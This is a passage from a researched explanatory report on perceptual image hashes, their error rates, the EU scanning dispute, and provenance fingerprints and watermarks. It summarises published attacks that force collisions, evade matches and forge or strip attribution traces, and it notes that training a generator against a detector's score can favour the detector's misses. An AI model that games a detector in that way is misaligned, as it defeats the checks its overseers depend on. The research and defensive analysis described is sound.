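The false positive rates that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report are the share of images in a set that collide with any different image in the same set. That share grows with the set, because each new image adds another possible collision. For unblurred portraits, they estimate 0.06 percent in a set of one million and 5.46 percent in a set of 100 million. If a company checked 100 million portraits against a fixed database of a million similar ones, about 0.06 percent of them, or some 57,000 photos, would falsely match. Misreading the 5.46 percent as the rate of matching a database would give 5.5 million.

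### PhotoDNA and the claimed error rates

PhotoDNA's 144 numbers take up 1,152 bits, far more than NeuralHash's 96. Even a slight edit usually changes some of these numbers, so a system has to accept near matches. A common measure of distance is the Euclidean one, which squares the difference between each pair of corresponding numbers, adds up the squares and takes the square root. In the absence of an official threshold, Steinebach recommended a Euclidean one between 150 and 175. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tried both values on the unblurred portraits:

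| Threshold | False matches | Images hashed before the first one | Similar portraits missed | Effective hash length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 pair | about 131,000 | 24.1% | 34.2 bits |
| 175 | 32 pairs | about 25,000 | 17.8% | 29.2 bits |

At the looser threshold, PhotoDNA's 1,152 bits distinguish portraits slightly less well than NeuralHash's 96. A longer code therefore does not guarantee fewer collisions.

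Steinebach had seen no false matches at either threshold in a test on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses. This is compatible with the portrait results because his photographs form only two million pairs. Even at the portraits' rate for threshold 175, he would have needed hundreds of times as many pairs to expect one false match. He also found that PhotoDNA recognised about 99 percent of recompressed and resized copies, whereas it missed about a fifth of the similar portraits. His copies all came from a single original, while the similar portraits include separate shots. Steinebach expected that a service checking billions of images might need a stricter threshold.

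The best-known claim about PhotoDNA is far more favourable, putting its false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. The European Commission repeated this figure in a 2023 report, describing it as "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it to 2019 testimony to the US Congress by Hany Farid, who helped create PhotoDNA. They found no explanation there of how he derived it. The same number appears in the requirements that Microsoft, the National Center and Farid drew up in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed, so it may have begun as a target rather than a measurement.

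Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that both functions miss this target by many orders of magnitude. However, they compare the target with the share of images that collide within a large set, which is a different quantity. If 1 in 50 billion describes a single comparison between two images, PhotoDNA at threshold 150 comes close, with one false match in about 20 billion pairs. Even if the true rate were 1 in 50 billion, a test of 20 billion pairs would produce at least one false match about a third of the time. At threshold 175, the false match rate is about 80 times the claimed rate.

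The 2008 wording suggests a stricter reading, because it limits how often the technology may misclassify an image, and the technology compares each image with a whole database. At threshold 150, about one portrait in 20,000 would falsely match something in a database of a million similar entries. That is more than two million times the claimed rate, so on this reading the researchers' conclusion holds, at least for portraits.

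The phrase "one in a trillion" has also been used for two different claims. Apple meant the chance per year of wrongly flagging an account, after the 30-match threshold. According to Steinebach, the National Center claimed that PhotoDNA itself had a false positive rate below one in a trillion and a miss rate below 2 percent. Steinebach suspected that the figure mixed test results with mathematical assumptions, and Wilde notes that nobody has published a method behind it.

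### How far the portrait results reach

Apple's own tests found far fewer false matches than the collision rate among celebrity portraits would predict. Besides the comparison of 100 million photographs, which produced three false matches, Apple checked about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography and found none. If the database had held a million entries, the portraits' collision rate would have produced nearly 300 false matches among the pornographic pictures.

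One likely reason is that collision rates are high only when both pictures are of the same narrow kind. A portrait is much more likely to collide with another portrait than with a picture of a room, and abuse databases are not collections of portraits. CelebA is narrow even for portraits, since most of its subjects face the camera and more than 70 percent are white. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that real abuse material may produce lower error rates. They asked organisations that hold such material to help test this, but none had agreed by the time they submitted their paper.

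Apple's tests are hard to interpret too. In *Revisiting First Impressions*, Lewis objected in August 2021 that the false match rate depends on the size of the database and the kinds of photos, and that Apple had disclosed neither. Some customers' pictures could also collide much more often than the average over 100 million photos. This is a real possibility because the portrait results show that NeuralHash's error rate can vary by a factor of hundreds between kinds of pictures.

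### The dispute over scanning private messages

These error rates matter most for proposals to scan private messages. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a regulation that would let authorities order services to detect abuse material. The European Parliament wants to limit detection to targeted cases. The Council, which represents the member governments, settled in November 2025 on a position that includes voluntary detection. Negotiators were due to discuss a new proposal in early December 2026.

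By 1 December, 594 scientists and researchers in 34 countries had signed *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), an open letter against the proposal. They argue that all widely used perceptual hashes are much less precise and secure than their makers claimed, that offenders can easily evade them, and that attackers could use them to generate false accusations against hundreds of thousands of people. They want authorities to scan only the messages of suspects whom a court has identified. They also object that scanning messages on a phone before encryption defeats the purpose of encryption, which would remain a problem even if the hashes were perfect. Preneel is a press contact for the letter and Leblanc-Albarel signed it, so the letter is not independent support for their findings.

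Child protection groups see the same tools as proven. In *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments*, the IWF argues that blocking known images at upload can limit their spread on encrypted services while protecting privacy. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection gives a fuller defence in *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies*, a reply to an earlier scientists' letter. The centre uses perceptual hashes to find and remove tens of thousands of images a day. Its director of IT complains that the scientists never define an acceptable number of errors, and notes that PhotoDNA never produced the large numbers of false positives that critics predicted.

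That record is good evidence about PhotoDNA on companies' own servers, where staff can review matches, but weaker evidence about scanning on phones, where attackers can extract the function. Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12 percent after appeals for 2024, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider in line with their estimates. But that rate also depends on who appeals and how much illegal material people upload, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

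Wilde thinks the law should treat known and new material separately. Developers can at least measure a hash's error rate by testing it against a list of known images, but nobody has a complete set of unseen abuse images on which to test a classifier. She also reports that in 2024 prosecutors in one German state declined to open about 2,300 investigations because someone had hijacked the suspects' accounts to post abuse material. In such cases, a correct hash match can still lead the police to an innocent person.

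The UK has so far left phone scanning out of its child safety rules. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stricter rules on 16 November. They extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. Large platforms will have to look for both known and new abuse material, but only in content that users share publicly (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). Ofcom said it had no power under the Online Safety Act to regulate devices. It expressed "a high degree of confidence" only in detection tools for abuse images.

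The rules would take effect in February 2027 if the UK Parliament approves them. A separate part of the Act lets Ofcom order a company to search private messages, but only with a tool accredited as meeting the government's accuracy standards. Those standards came into force in September 2026, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced an accredited tool.

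## Why do these functions collide, and when does the weakness carry over to another tool?

Learned fingerprints collide for three reasons. They compress, so many pictures must share each code. They give similar pictures similar codes, so the pictures that share a code are not scattered at random. They also respond smoothly to small changes, so anyone looking for a collision can tell whether a change has brought them closer. A cryptographic hash only compresses, which does little harm by itself.

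### Compression, similarity and smoothness

Both NeuralHash and an ideal 96-bit cryptographic hash assign each code to an average of 2^3,110,304 possible pictures. But the cryptographic hash would give even the most similar pictures unrelated codes, so searching for a collision would work no better than guessing.

A fingerprint has to give copies of a picture the same code, so it can't scatter similar pictures across unrelated codes. But this can't hold for every pair of pictures that look the same. Suppose a photograph of a dog fades into a photograph of a boat in thousands of steps, each too small to see. If each step kept the code of the one before, the dog and the boat would have the same code. A useful fingerprint must therefore change its code somewhere between two pictures that nobody can tell apart. A system that tolerates a few differing bits can still match those two, but at some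 point in the fade the code has to differ from the dog's by more than the system allows, ideally after the picture has stopped looking like the dog.

Smoothness makes a search fast. Suppose a lock has 96 switches and opens in only one setting. With no other feedback, opening it can take 2^96 tries. If a display shows how many switches are right, 97 tries are enough, because flipping each switch in turn shows which of its two positions is right. Pictures are harder than switches, since changing a few pixels can affect many bits of the fingerprint at once. Still, the 1,200 or so rounds that Struppek and colleagues needed are far closer to 97 than to the 4 × 10^24 guesses that an ideal hash would require. With SHA-256, the display would be useless, because a file that differs from the target by one bit has a hash no closer to the target's than any other file's.

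Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020), in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, traced the weakness of image hashes to this combination. With white-box access, they forced exact collisions in nine 256-bit functions at success rates of 94 to 100 percent. The rates were 97 to 100 percent for the three functions that contained no neural network. Unaltered pictures almost never collided in any of the nine, so a low rate of natural collisions is a poor guide to how easily someone can force one.

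### NeuralHash is approximately linear

A function is linear if mixing two inputs mixes their outputs in the same proportions. Bhatia and Meng (2022) found in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NEURALHASH* that NeuralHash is close to linear. They blended pairs of unrelated photographs in gradually changing proportions and compared each blend's code with the codes of the two originals. On average over a large set of pairs, as the blend moved from the first photograph to the second, the share of bits matching the first photograph's code fell and the share matching the second's rose, both in nearly straight lines. An ideal perceptual hash would keep the first photograph's code for as long as the blend looked like that photograph, switch to unrelated codes in the middle, and end on the second photograph's code.

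Two unrelated pictures share about half of their 96 bits. As one is blended into the other, the share of bits that the blend has in common with the first picture falls in a straight line from 100 percent to 50. An equal blend therefore shares about 75 percent of its bits, or 72, with each original, whereas with an ideal hash it would share about 48. Anyone who knows the codes of two pictures can thus predict much of the code of a blend without looking inside the function. NeuralHash's matrix multiplication is linear by design, but the neural network before it contains many non-linear steps, and the result suggests that these largely fail to break up the linear pattern.

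This regularity gives an outsider some of the feedback that would otherwise require white-box access. Using only computed codes, Bhatia and Meng changed the codes of all 10,000 photographs they tried, with an average structural similarity to the originals of 0.98. Forcing matches was much harder, and they found no exact collisions. Their pictures agreed with a target code on roughly 77 of the 96 bits on average, so even a system that tolerated eight differing bits would have rejected the typical attempt.

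As a remedy, they proposed running the finished NeuralHash through SHA-256. Copies with the same NeuralHash would still match exactly, but pictures with slightly different NeuralHashes would get unrelated final codes, so an outsider could no longer tell how close they were to colliding. In their tests, this greatly hindered the search for near-collisions. As they expected, it did nothing against evasion, because two pictures with different NeuralHashes still get different final codes. It also prevents the system from accepting matches that differ by a few bits. And it would not stop an attacker who has the network, since two pictures that collide at any stage of the computation also collide at every later stage.

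### Reacting to the wrong changes

Evasion changes a picture's code through edits a person would overlook, while a forced collision gives a forged picture the same code as a target that looks completely different. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that image classifiers suffer from both problems. They could replace almost everything visible in a photograph without changing any of a network's 1,000 outputs.

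A simpler test shows that high accuracy doesn't prevent this. The researchers trained a network to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 10, in 100 dimensions. It reached 100 percent accuracy, but they could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. They attribute the problem largely to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for using enough clues to pick the right category but not for using every clue that matters. Contrastive training has a similar problem, because once a network separates all its training pairs, the objective doesn't push it to respond to other differences between pictures.

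Making a network less sensitive to small changes can make it more likely to miss changes that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They used handwritten digits, which they describe as the only image task on which networks could then withstand sizeable changes. For 87 percent of test digits, one network provably kept the original digit's correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit within which a network's decision is proven to stay the same is called a certified radius.

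But changes of that size can turn one digit into another. When the researchers altered digits by hand within the radius, the network agreed with human labellers only 12 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof was sound, but the network's decision stayed the same when it should have changed.

The same problem affects matching thresholds. If the system measures some copy of a picture as further from the original than some different picture, no threshold can accept the copy and reject the different picture. Avoiding this requires a distance measure that always ranks matching pictures closer than non-matching ones. For classification, Tramèr and colleagues proved that building such a measure is as hard as solving the task perfectly, since anyone who had it could label a new picture by finding the nearest labelled one. Digits are a very simple case,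 but the threshold argument applies to any kind of picture.

### What adaptive queries do to a linear sketch

Theorists have studied a simpler version of the problem. A linear sketch replaces a long list of numbers with a shorter list of weighted sums, from which a program estimates some property of the original. The best-studied property is the Euclidean norm, which is the length of the arrow whose coordinates are the numbers in the original list. A sketch that preserves lengths also preserves distances, because the distance between two inputs is the length of their difference.

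Every linear sketch with fewer sums than inputs has blind directions, which are ways to change the input without changing any of the sums. For example, a sketch of three numbers x, y and z might keep only x − y and y − z. Both sums are zero for (0, 0, 0), (5, 5, 5) and (5000, 5000, 5000). Anyone who knows which sums the sketch keeps can find such inputs with school algebra.

Hardt and Woodruff (2012) proved in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* that keeping the sums secret does not help for long. Their attacker submits inputs, sees only the answers, and uses earlier answers to choose later inputs. The program only has to distinguish short inputs from ones that are at least B times as long, where B can be large. Unless the sketch has nearly as many sums as there are input numbers, the attacker can find inputs on which the program often errs. The number of queries needed grows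 like a fixed power of the number of sums and of B, rather than doubling with each added sum. The attack works even if the program has unlimited computing power, because every accurate answer reveals a little about which changes to the input affect the sums.

In *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, Cohen and Stemmer (2026) nearly settle how many queries this takes. For a sketch of k sums and a fixed level of accuracy, their attack needs about k² queries, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the best known defences withstand about that many. The attack works even if the program knows the attacker's method and changes how it answers after every query. It forces a batch of queries on which close to half of the answers are wrong, about as many as with random guessing. For 96 sums, k² is about 9,200, but the theorem leaves out constant factors that could make the real number much larger.

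If all the inputs are fixed in advance, the number of queries a good sketch can answer grows exponentially with k. The inputs in a benchmark are fixed in advance, so a tool can do well on a very large benchmark and still fail soon after someone starts choosing inputs based on its answers.

None of these theorems applies directly to NeuralHash, which is only approximately linear, keeps only the signs of its sums, and returns codes instead of lengths. Hardt and Woodruff also allowed inputs to be any real numbers, but each colour value in a pixel has only 256 levels. *Lifting Linear Sketches* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the attack to whole numbers within a limited range.

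Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024) proved a related result for locality-sensitive hashing, the broad family of functions that includes perceptual hashes. *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* studies searches for near matches among strings of bits. It assumes that one stored string is far from all the others and that the attacker knows the stored strings but not the hash functions. If the search misses a near match with probability one in a million, finding a miss by random trials takes about a million queries. The paper's attack takes a number of queries proportional to the base-2 logarithm of a million, which is about 20, multiplied by another logarithm that depends on the matching distance.

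### What a hash can keep secure

Cryptographers have also worked out which kinds of similarity a hash can preserve safely. In *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions*, Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan (2019) defined functions whose codes reveal a chosen fact about two inputs, such as whether they are close. In the strongest version, even an attacker who has the complete function can't find, in any practical amount of time, two inputs whose codes give the wrong answer. Such inputs exist because the function compresses, but finding them would require breaking a cryptographic assumption.

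Their simpler construction compares long strings of bits. It selects the same overlapping sets of positions, many of them, from every string and runs the bits in each set through a cryptographic hash. Two strings count as close if most of these hashed pieces match. If the strings have 1,000 bits and each piece covers ten of them, strings that differ in five positions agree on about 95 percent of the pieces, while strings that differ in 300 agree on about 3 percent. To make two distant strings look close, an attacker would have to find different pieces with the same cryptographic hash.

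Replacing a piece with its hash saves space only if the piece is longer than the hash, so in practice pieces need hundreds of bits or more. As a result, the function can tolerate only very small differences. If each piece covered 1,000 bits of a much longer string, a 1 percent difference between two strings would leave almost no piece intact. Boyle and colleagues also proved that no such function can exist when the margin between "close" and "far" is too narrow, and that none can exist for some other simple properties, such as which of two numbers is larger.

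Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025), in *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, applied the idea to pictures, measuring distance as the total difference between their pixel values. They proved that no picture within the chosen distance can evade a match. Their evidence against forced collisions is weaker, and the codes get longer as the tolerated distance increases. Brightening every colour value of a 224 by 224 picture by one level out of 256 makes no visible difference. By their formula, a function that treated the picture as a whole would need a code of at least 2.5 million bits to tolerate this change, more than twice the size of the uncompressed picture. A slight crop can change the pixel values far more.

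Cryptography can protect a precisely defined distance, but a fingerprint needs to track likeness as people see it. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that rounded random sums of whole numbers can preserve Euclidean distance, within a possibly large margin of error, against attackers with limited computing power. This is compatible with the attacks on linear sketches, which defeat more precise estimates. Turning the result into a collision-resistant hash for meaning would first require an embedding that converts likeness into distance without collisions of its own, a problem the paper identifies but leaves open. In NeuralHash, the neural network is supposed to do this conversion, and a secure final step could not undo the network's own collisions.

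### A neural network that may resist collisions

Some neural networks may resist collisions, but not in a way that helps a fingerprint. In *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?*, Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) studied a single-layer network whose weights are all 1 or −1. They held the data fixed and treated the weights as the input, so a collision means two sets of weights that agree on the label of every item in the data. An ordinary network of this kind chooses each label by the sign of a weighted sum. Theirs applies a square wave to the sum, so the label switches back and forth as the sum grows.

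The team calculated that, with suitable settings, the collisions fall into separate groups with none in between. This pattern, called an overlap gap, provably defeats algorithms whose answer changes only a little when the problem changes a little. Two search algorithms the team tried also stopped working sooner than the calculation predicted. These results suggest that collisions are hard to find but don't prove it, since another type of algorithm might succeed. For example, linear problems can have similarly separated solutions, yet ordinary algebra solves them quickly.

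The stripes would ruin a fingerprint. In the toy fingerprint with three bits, the third bit depended on the first number minus the second, which was −0.20 for the original, −0.16 for its light edit and −0.80 for the unrelated image. Suppose the single boundary at zero were replaced with stripes 0.03 wide, counted from zero, that alternate between 0 and 1. The original and its light edit would fall in neighbouring stripes and get different bits, while the unrelated image would get the same bit as the original.

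Wider stripes would give more copies matching fingerprints, but the evidence that a compressing network resists collisions holds only when the stripes are narrow enough. Even then, it doesn't cover collisions between nearly identical inputs. Benedetti and colleagues deal with those by putting an error-correcting code in front of the network, which spreads the inputs so far apart that no two are nearly identical. But a fingerprint is meant to match nearly identical inputs. The network may resist collisions because it no longer preserves similarity, so it is a candidate for a new cryptographic hash rather than a safer perceptual one.

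### Four conditions for the weakness to carry over

Any tool that compares embeddings shares the similarity and smoothness of a fingerprint, whatever its purpose. Whether that leads to forced errors also depends on who uses the tool and how. The weakness carries over when all of the following hold:

1. The tool decides by closeness in a space that preserves similarity.
2. Someone who gains from an error controls the input.
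3. That party can compute the tool's output, query the tool or imitate it.
4. Nothing independent checks the result.

If nobody who supplies inputs gains from an error, only natural errors remain, such as NeuralHash's false matches between portraits. But an operator can't always tell who gains, and someone who wants to discredit a filter gains from any error.

Attackers can have different degrees of access to a function. White-box attacks succeeded on nearly every picture with both NeuralHash and PhotoDNA. With black-box access, the results depend on the limits the researchers set, such as the cap on queries in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. Attacking an imitation of the function is the least certain route, and the evidence on it conflicts. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer made collisions that carried over to hashes of other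 lengths and to other network designs, whereas the forgeries that Prokos and colleagues made with imitations all failed on the real functions. A secret key can restrict access, but the results on linear sketches show that an attacker may be able to learn the key from the tool's answers.

A check is independent only if the inputs that fool the tool are no more likely than others to fool the check. Two networks trained on the same pictures may fail this test. Many checks also cover only one kind of error. Apple's reviewers could have caught a forged match, but nobody would have looked at photographs that didn't match. Apple's plan therefore met all four conditions when the attack was evasion, but did not meet the last one when the attack was a forged match.

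### When training takes the attacker's place

These conditions can hold without a human attacker. Suppose a developer trains an image generator to avoid violent pictures and uses a detector's output as part of the training score. The training process adjusts the generator towards pictures that the detector classifies as non-violent. Some of those pictures contain violence that the detector missed, and they get the same score as pictures with no violence. The training process therefore favours the detector's errors, as a human attacker would, and it controls the detector's input because it shapes what the generator produces.

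Training also supplies the access an attacker needs. If the program calculates how each change to a picture would affect the detector's output, it has the same access as a white-box attacker. If it receives only the detector's verdicts, it is making black-box queries, and a long training run can make millions of them. Neither the generator nor the program has to be trying to deceive anyone. How often training leads to violence the detector misses, rather than to less violence, depends on which is easier to reach, and we can't determine that from the theorems on sketches.

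Updating the detector repeatedly may not stop the attack. In Cohen and Stemmer's theorem, the attack succeeds even if the program changes, after every query, how it calculates its answer from the sums, because the sums stay fixed. The theorem covers only linear sketches, but developers do something similar when they keep an embedding fixed and retrain only the final classifier. A second detector is a safer check if its outputs are not used in the training score. Otherwise, the same search works against both detectors.

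## Can fingerprints and watermarks prove where a file came from?

Neither a fingerprint nor a watermark can prove on its own where a file came from. A digital signature comes closest because it proves that a particular party signed this exact file, although the party's claims about the file may be false. Platforms often strip signatures from uploaded files, and fingerprints and watermarks are most useful for finding those missing signatures. Both survive many ordinary edits, but an attacker who knows how they work can often remove or forge them.

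### Four ways to trace a file

Signed metadata is a record of a file's origin and editing history that travels with the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft helped found in 2021. More than 6,000 members and affiliates now support it, according to Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*. A camera, editing program or image generator writes the record, called a manifest, adds a cryptographic hash of the file's contents, and signs the result. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check the signature. If one pixel of the image or one word of the manifest has changed, the check fails. C2PA calls the hash a hard binding because it ties the manifest to one exact file.

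A company can also store fingerprints of everything its generator has produced and check any picture it wants to trace against them. This requires no change to the pictures and works for old archives, but any lookup can match the wrong entry.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a program adds to a picture, sound or video before release and that a matching decoder can read later. The decoder can check whether a file has the mark without a registry, but this doesn't help with files that nobody marked.

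Image generators also leave accidental traces, such as slight irregularities in colour or fine texture, that differ between models. An outside investigator can collect pictures from each model and train a classifier to tell them apart, without help from the companies that run the models.

Attackers may want to remove this evidence or forge it. Removing it lets a generated picture pass as a photograph, or hides which model made it. This harms the people the picture deceives or depicts, because they can no longer trace it. Forging it can get a company blamed for a picture its model never made, or lead the public to dismiss a genuine photograph as AI-generated. In a fingerprint registry, removal corresponds to evasion and forgery to a second-preimage attack.

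### How a soft binding recovers lost metadata

Resizing a picture, taking a screenshot of it or uploading it to a platform can strip its manifest or invalidate the manifest's hash, as Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni explain in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026). C2PA therefore lets publishers add a soft binding, which is a fingerprint or watermark meant to survive such changes and identify the file. The publisher stores the manifest in an online repository under that identifier. Someone who finds a copy without its manifest can then compute the fingerprint or read the watermark and use it to look up the manifest. In September 2026, C2PA's list of soft-binding algorithms had 44 entries for watermarks and 9 for fingerprints.

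The recovered manifest is only a candidate, and the current version of the standard forbids using a soft binding in place of the hash. Kazempourradi and colleagues, who work for a company that makes provenance software, measured how often such a lookup finds the right record. They built a registry of nearly 99,000 product photographs, made copies of some with compression, cropping, rotation and other edits, and tested 21 fingerprints. They set each fingerprint's threshold so that unrelated pictures would match about once in ten million comparisons.

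The best fingerprint recognised 75.5 percent of the edited copies, but its developers trained it on data licensed only for non-commercial research. The best one that a company could freely deploy was DINOv2, a general-purpose image embedding, which recognised 65.0 percent. PDQ in its standard form recognised 49.5 percent. Compression hardly affected any of them, but cropping made a large difference. When a copy kept only the middle 70 percent of each side, PDQ never ranked the right original first, while one of the trained copy detectors did so 98 percent of the time.

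Even at that rate, false matches become more frequent as a registry grows, as they do with a database of banned pictures. With 100,000 entries, about 1 percent of lookups for unregistered pictures would produce a false match. With ten million entries, each such lookup would produce one false match on average, and about 63 percent would produce at least one if the comparisons were independent. Keeping that share at 1 percent would require a false-match rate of one in a billion comparisons, which is lower than the benchmark could measure.

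Most real registries also contain near-copies, such as the same artwork printed on several phone cases. When the team counted these as different items, it had to tighten the thresholds so much that no fingerprint matched more than 24 percent of the edited copies. Checking whether details in the two pictures lined up did not help, because the details in near-copies line up too. A registry can avoid much of this loss by grouping versions of one design, but a match then identifies the design rather than the signed file.

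Deliberate attacks did far more damage. With white-box access, the researchers evaded every trained fingerprint they attacked, on every picture they tried, using changes too small to see. Forging a match with a chosen registry entry was harder, but still practical against the fingerprints that recognised the most edited copies, which were the easiest to forge. It succeeded for 87 percent of unrelated pictures against the best of these, and for 60 percent against another trained copy detector. Slightly larger changes raised those rates to 100 and 97 percent. The rate was 36 percent for the smaller version of DINOv2, and only 6 percent for PDQ even with much more visible changes. Each test used just 100 registered pictures, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are large.

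Publishing a fingerprint in the manifest can also reveal what the original image looks like. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a network to turn learned fingerprints back into small pictures, which showed the original's colours, layout and type of object. They advise companies to keep raw fingerprints on their own servers.

Adding a watermark makes recovery somewhat more likely. TrustMark, an openly licensed watermark, gave the right identifier for 62 percent of edited copies, and the DINOv2 fingerprint did so for 61 percent. At least one of the two worked for 69 percent. The gain is small because both fail on large crops, strong rotations and screenshots. In audio, the watermark worked for 24 percent of edited copies and the fingerprint for 67 percent. In video, the watermark passed 92 percent of the time, but that test only checked for one expected key rather than identifying a key among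 many.

Watermarks and fingerprints can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark stopped ISCC, the only open standard among the fingerprints on C2PA's list, from matching 62.0 percent of pictures to their originals. A publisher that uses both should therefore compute the fingerprint from the watermarked picture.

### Microsoft's two routes to high confidence

In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) examined what a checker could conclude from each of the 60 possible combinations of results from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one the company had signed. In all 20, either the manifest was still attached and valid, or a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file.

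Both routes end with an exact cryptographic comparison, so the watermark only helps to find the manifest. The watermark route works when a platform strips the manifest but leaves the picture untouched. If the platform also recompresses the picture, the hash no longer matches and the result drops to low confidence, even when the watermark survives. Many of the edited copies in the benchmark would get this low-confidence result.

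The study concludes that fingerprinting cannot provide high-confidence validation because of collisions, attacks, and the cost of storing enough material for people to review possible matches. In principle, though, a fingerprint could lead to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly, and that match would be as certain as one found through a watermark. The objection is therefore strongest when the hashes differ, which is when an investigator would most want the fingerprint's help. Young and colleagues still recommend fingerprints for forensic work, where an expert can examine each possible match.

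High confidence also depends on where the file was made. The researchers assume that the generator and the signing service both run in a secure data centre. An ordinary offline camera is less secure, because its owner may be able to extract the signing key or feed the camera false data. Camera makers would need to protect the key in dedicated hardware. A company can therefore certify its AI-generated pictures more easily than a photographer can certify a real one. The researchers also expect that the most capable attackers, such as governments, could defeat all three methods. They reached their conclusions by working through scenarios rather than measuring success rates, and they work for a company that helped create C2PA.

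### Making real pictures look synthetic

The same study describes reversal attacks, which make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. For example, someone could open a real news photograph in an AI editor and make a trivial change. The editor correctly records that AI modified the picture and adds a watermark. A simple checker then reports "AI-generated or modified", which people can cite to discredit the photograph. The signature and watermark are unbroken and the report is accurate, but it misleads because it leaves out how little changed.

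Young and colleagues suggest showing viewers which part of the picture changed, with a small copy of the original where possible. They also want public tools to display only high-confidence results by default. That would reduce misleading labels but leave many pictures unlabeled, and the researchers worry that the public may come to distrust genuine pictures that have no label.

A valid manifest can also describe an AI-generated picture as the product of human editing, because C2PA doesn't require signers to disclose that AI made it. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, produced such files from 500 watermarked AI-generated pictures. The manifest passed its check and didn't mention AI, while the watermark identified the picture as AI-generated. As far as the researchers know, no deployed checker compares the manifest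 with the watermark.

Nemecek and colleagues built a tool that checks both signals for contradictions, and it classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including compressed and cropped ones. This is limited evidence because they had added the watermarks themselves and none of the test edits aimed to remove them. If someone removes the watermark first, there is no contradiction to find. They do show that checking both signals together is easy and catches careless deception.

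### Traces that generators leave by accident

Manifests and watermarks both require the cooperation of whoever runs the generator. Generators also leave accidental traces in their pictures without anyone's cooperation, and researchers have reported more than 90 percent accuracy in using these traces to tell which model made a picture. Yao and Juarez (2025), in *Smudged Fingerprints*, tested whether that accuracy holds up when someone tries to interfere. They attacked 14 published methods by making hard-to-see changes to pictures of faces from 12 image generators.

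Removal often succeeded more than 80 percent of the time with white-box access and more than 50 percent with black-box access. Ordinary edits defeated many methods in over half of cases, and one method in over 90 percent. Yao said in the University of Edinburgh's *Deepfake detection techniques vulnerable to attack study finds* that the team had expected sophisticated attacks to work, but the effect of simple edits was a wake-up call.

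Forgery was harder than removal, because a removal attack succeeds if the classifier attributes the picture to any of the 11 wrong generators, while a forgery has to produce one in particular. White-box forgery still succeeded more than 97 percent of the time against four of the methods, but without access to the classifier, the best rate was about 26 percent. Removal and forgery no longer differ when a tool only classifies pictures as real or generated, since removing the signs of a generator also makes the tool classify the picture as real.

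Two of the methods resisted black-box attacks well, but white-box removal succeeded against them 91 and 100 percent of the time. The more accurate methods tended to be easier to attack. None of the 14 methods was both accurate and robust against every type of attacker.

### Hiding the question from the attacker

Yao and Juarez (2025) tried to fix this in a follow-up, *SPRINT*, with a keyed detector, whose decision depends on a secret held by the verifier. For each generator, the verifier uses a secret key to choose 32 of the 196,608 colour values in a 256-by-256-pixel picture. It then trains a network on that generator's pictures to predict those values from the whole picture. The network learns how the pixels in that generator's pictures relate to one another, so it predicts the values more accurately for those pictures than for other generators' pictures. To trace a picture, the verifier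 runs all the networks and picks the generator whose network makes the smallest error.

An attacker can know all of this and still not know which 32 values matter. If they guess a set of 32 at random, the chance that it contains even one of the true values is about 1 in 190. A network trained on the guess therefore learns a different task, and pictures altered to fool it rarely fool the real one.

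The table compares SPRINT with three public methods on the same 12 generators. In the "informed" columns, the attacker knows how each method works. For the public methods, this includes the detector itself, but for SPRINT the attacker has to guess the secret. In the "imitation" columns, the attacker has only pictures labelled by generator and trains their own classifier to attack.

| Method | Accuracy without attack | Removal, informed | Forgery, informed | Removal, imitation | Forgery, imitation |
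|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang20 (public) | 98.38% | 100% | 99.28% | 89.83% | 6.08% |
| Song24-Freq (public) | 85.08% | 31.59% | 3.11% | 74.29% | 6.71% |
| Song24-RGB (public) | 64.24% | 95.36% | 12.56% | 2.92% | 0.44% |
| SPRINT (keyed) | 99.17% | 0.54% | 0.10% | 1.02% | 0.19% |

The informed attacks don't compare the methods on equal terms, because only the public methods faced an attacker who had the real detector. The imitation attacks are a fairer comparison, and SPRINT did best there too. Song24-RGB was nearly as robust, but it misidentifies the generator of more than a third of unaltered pictures.

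SPRINT also worked on six versions of one generator that differed only in their training data and how their developers augmented it, with 98.83 percent accuracy. Attacks succeeded in about 1 percent of cases or fewer, except for simple resizing, which removed the traces in 2.35 percent.

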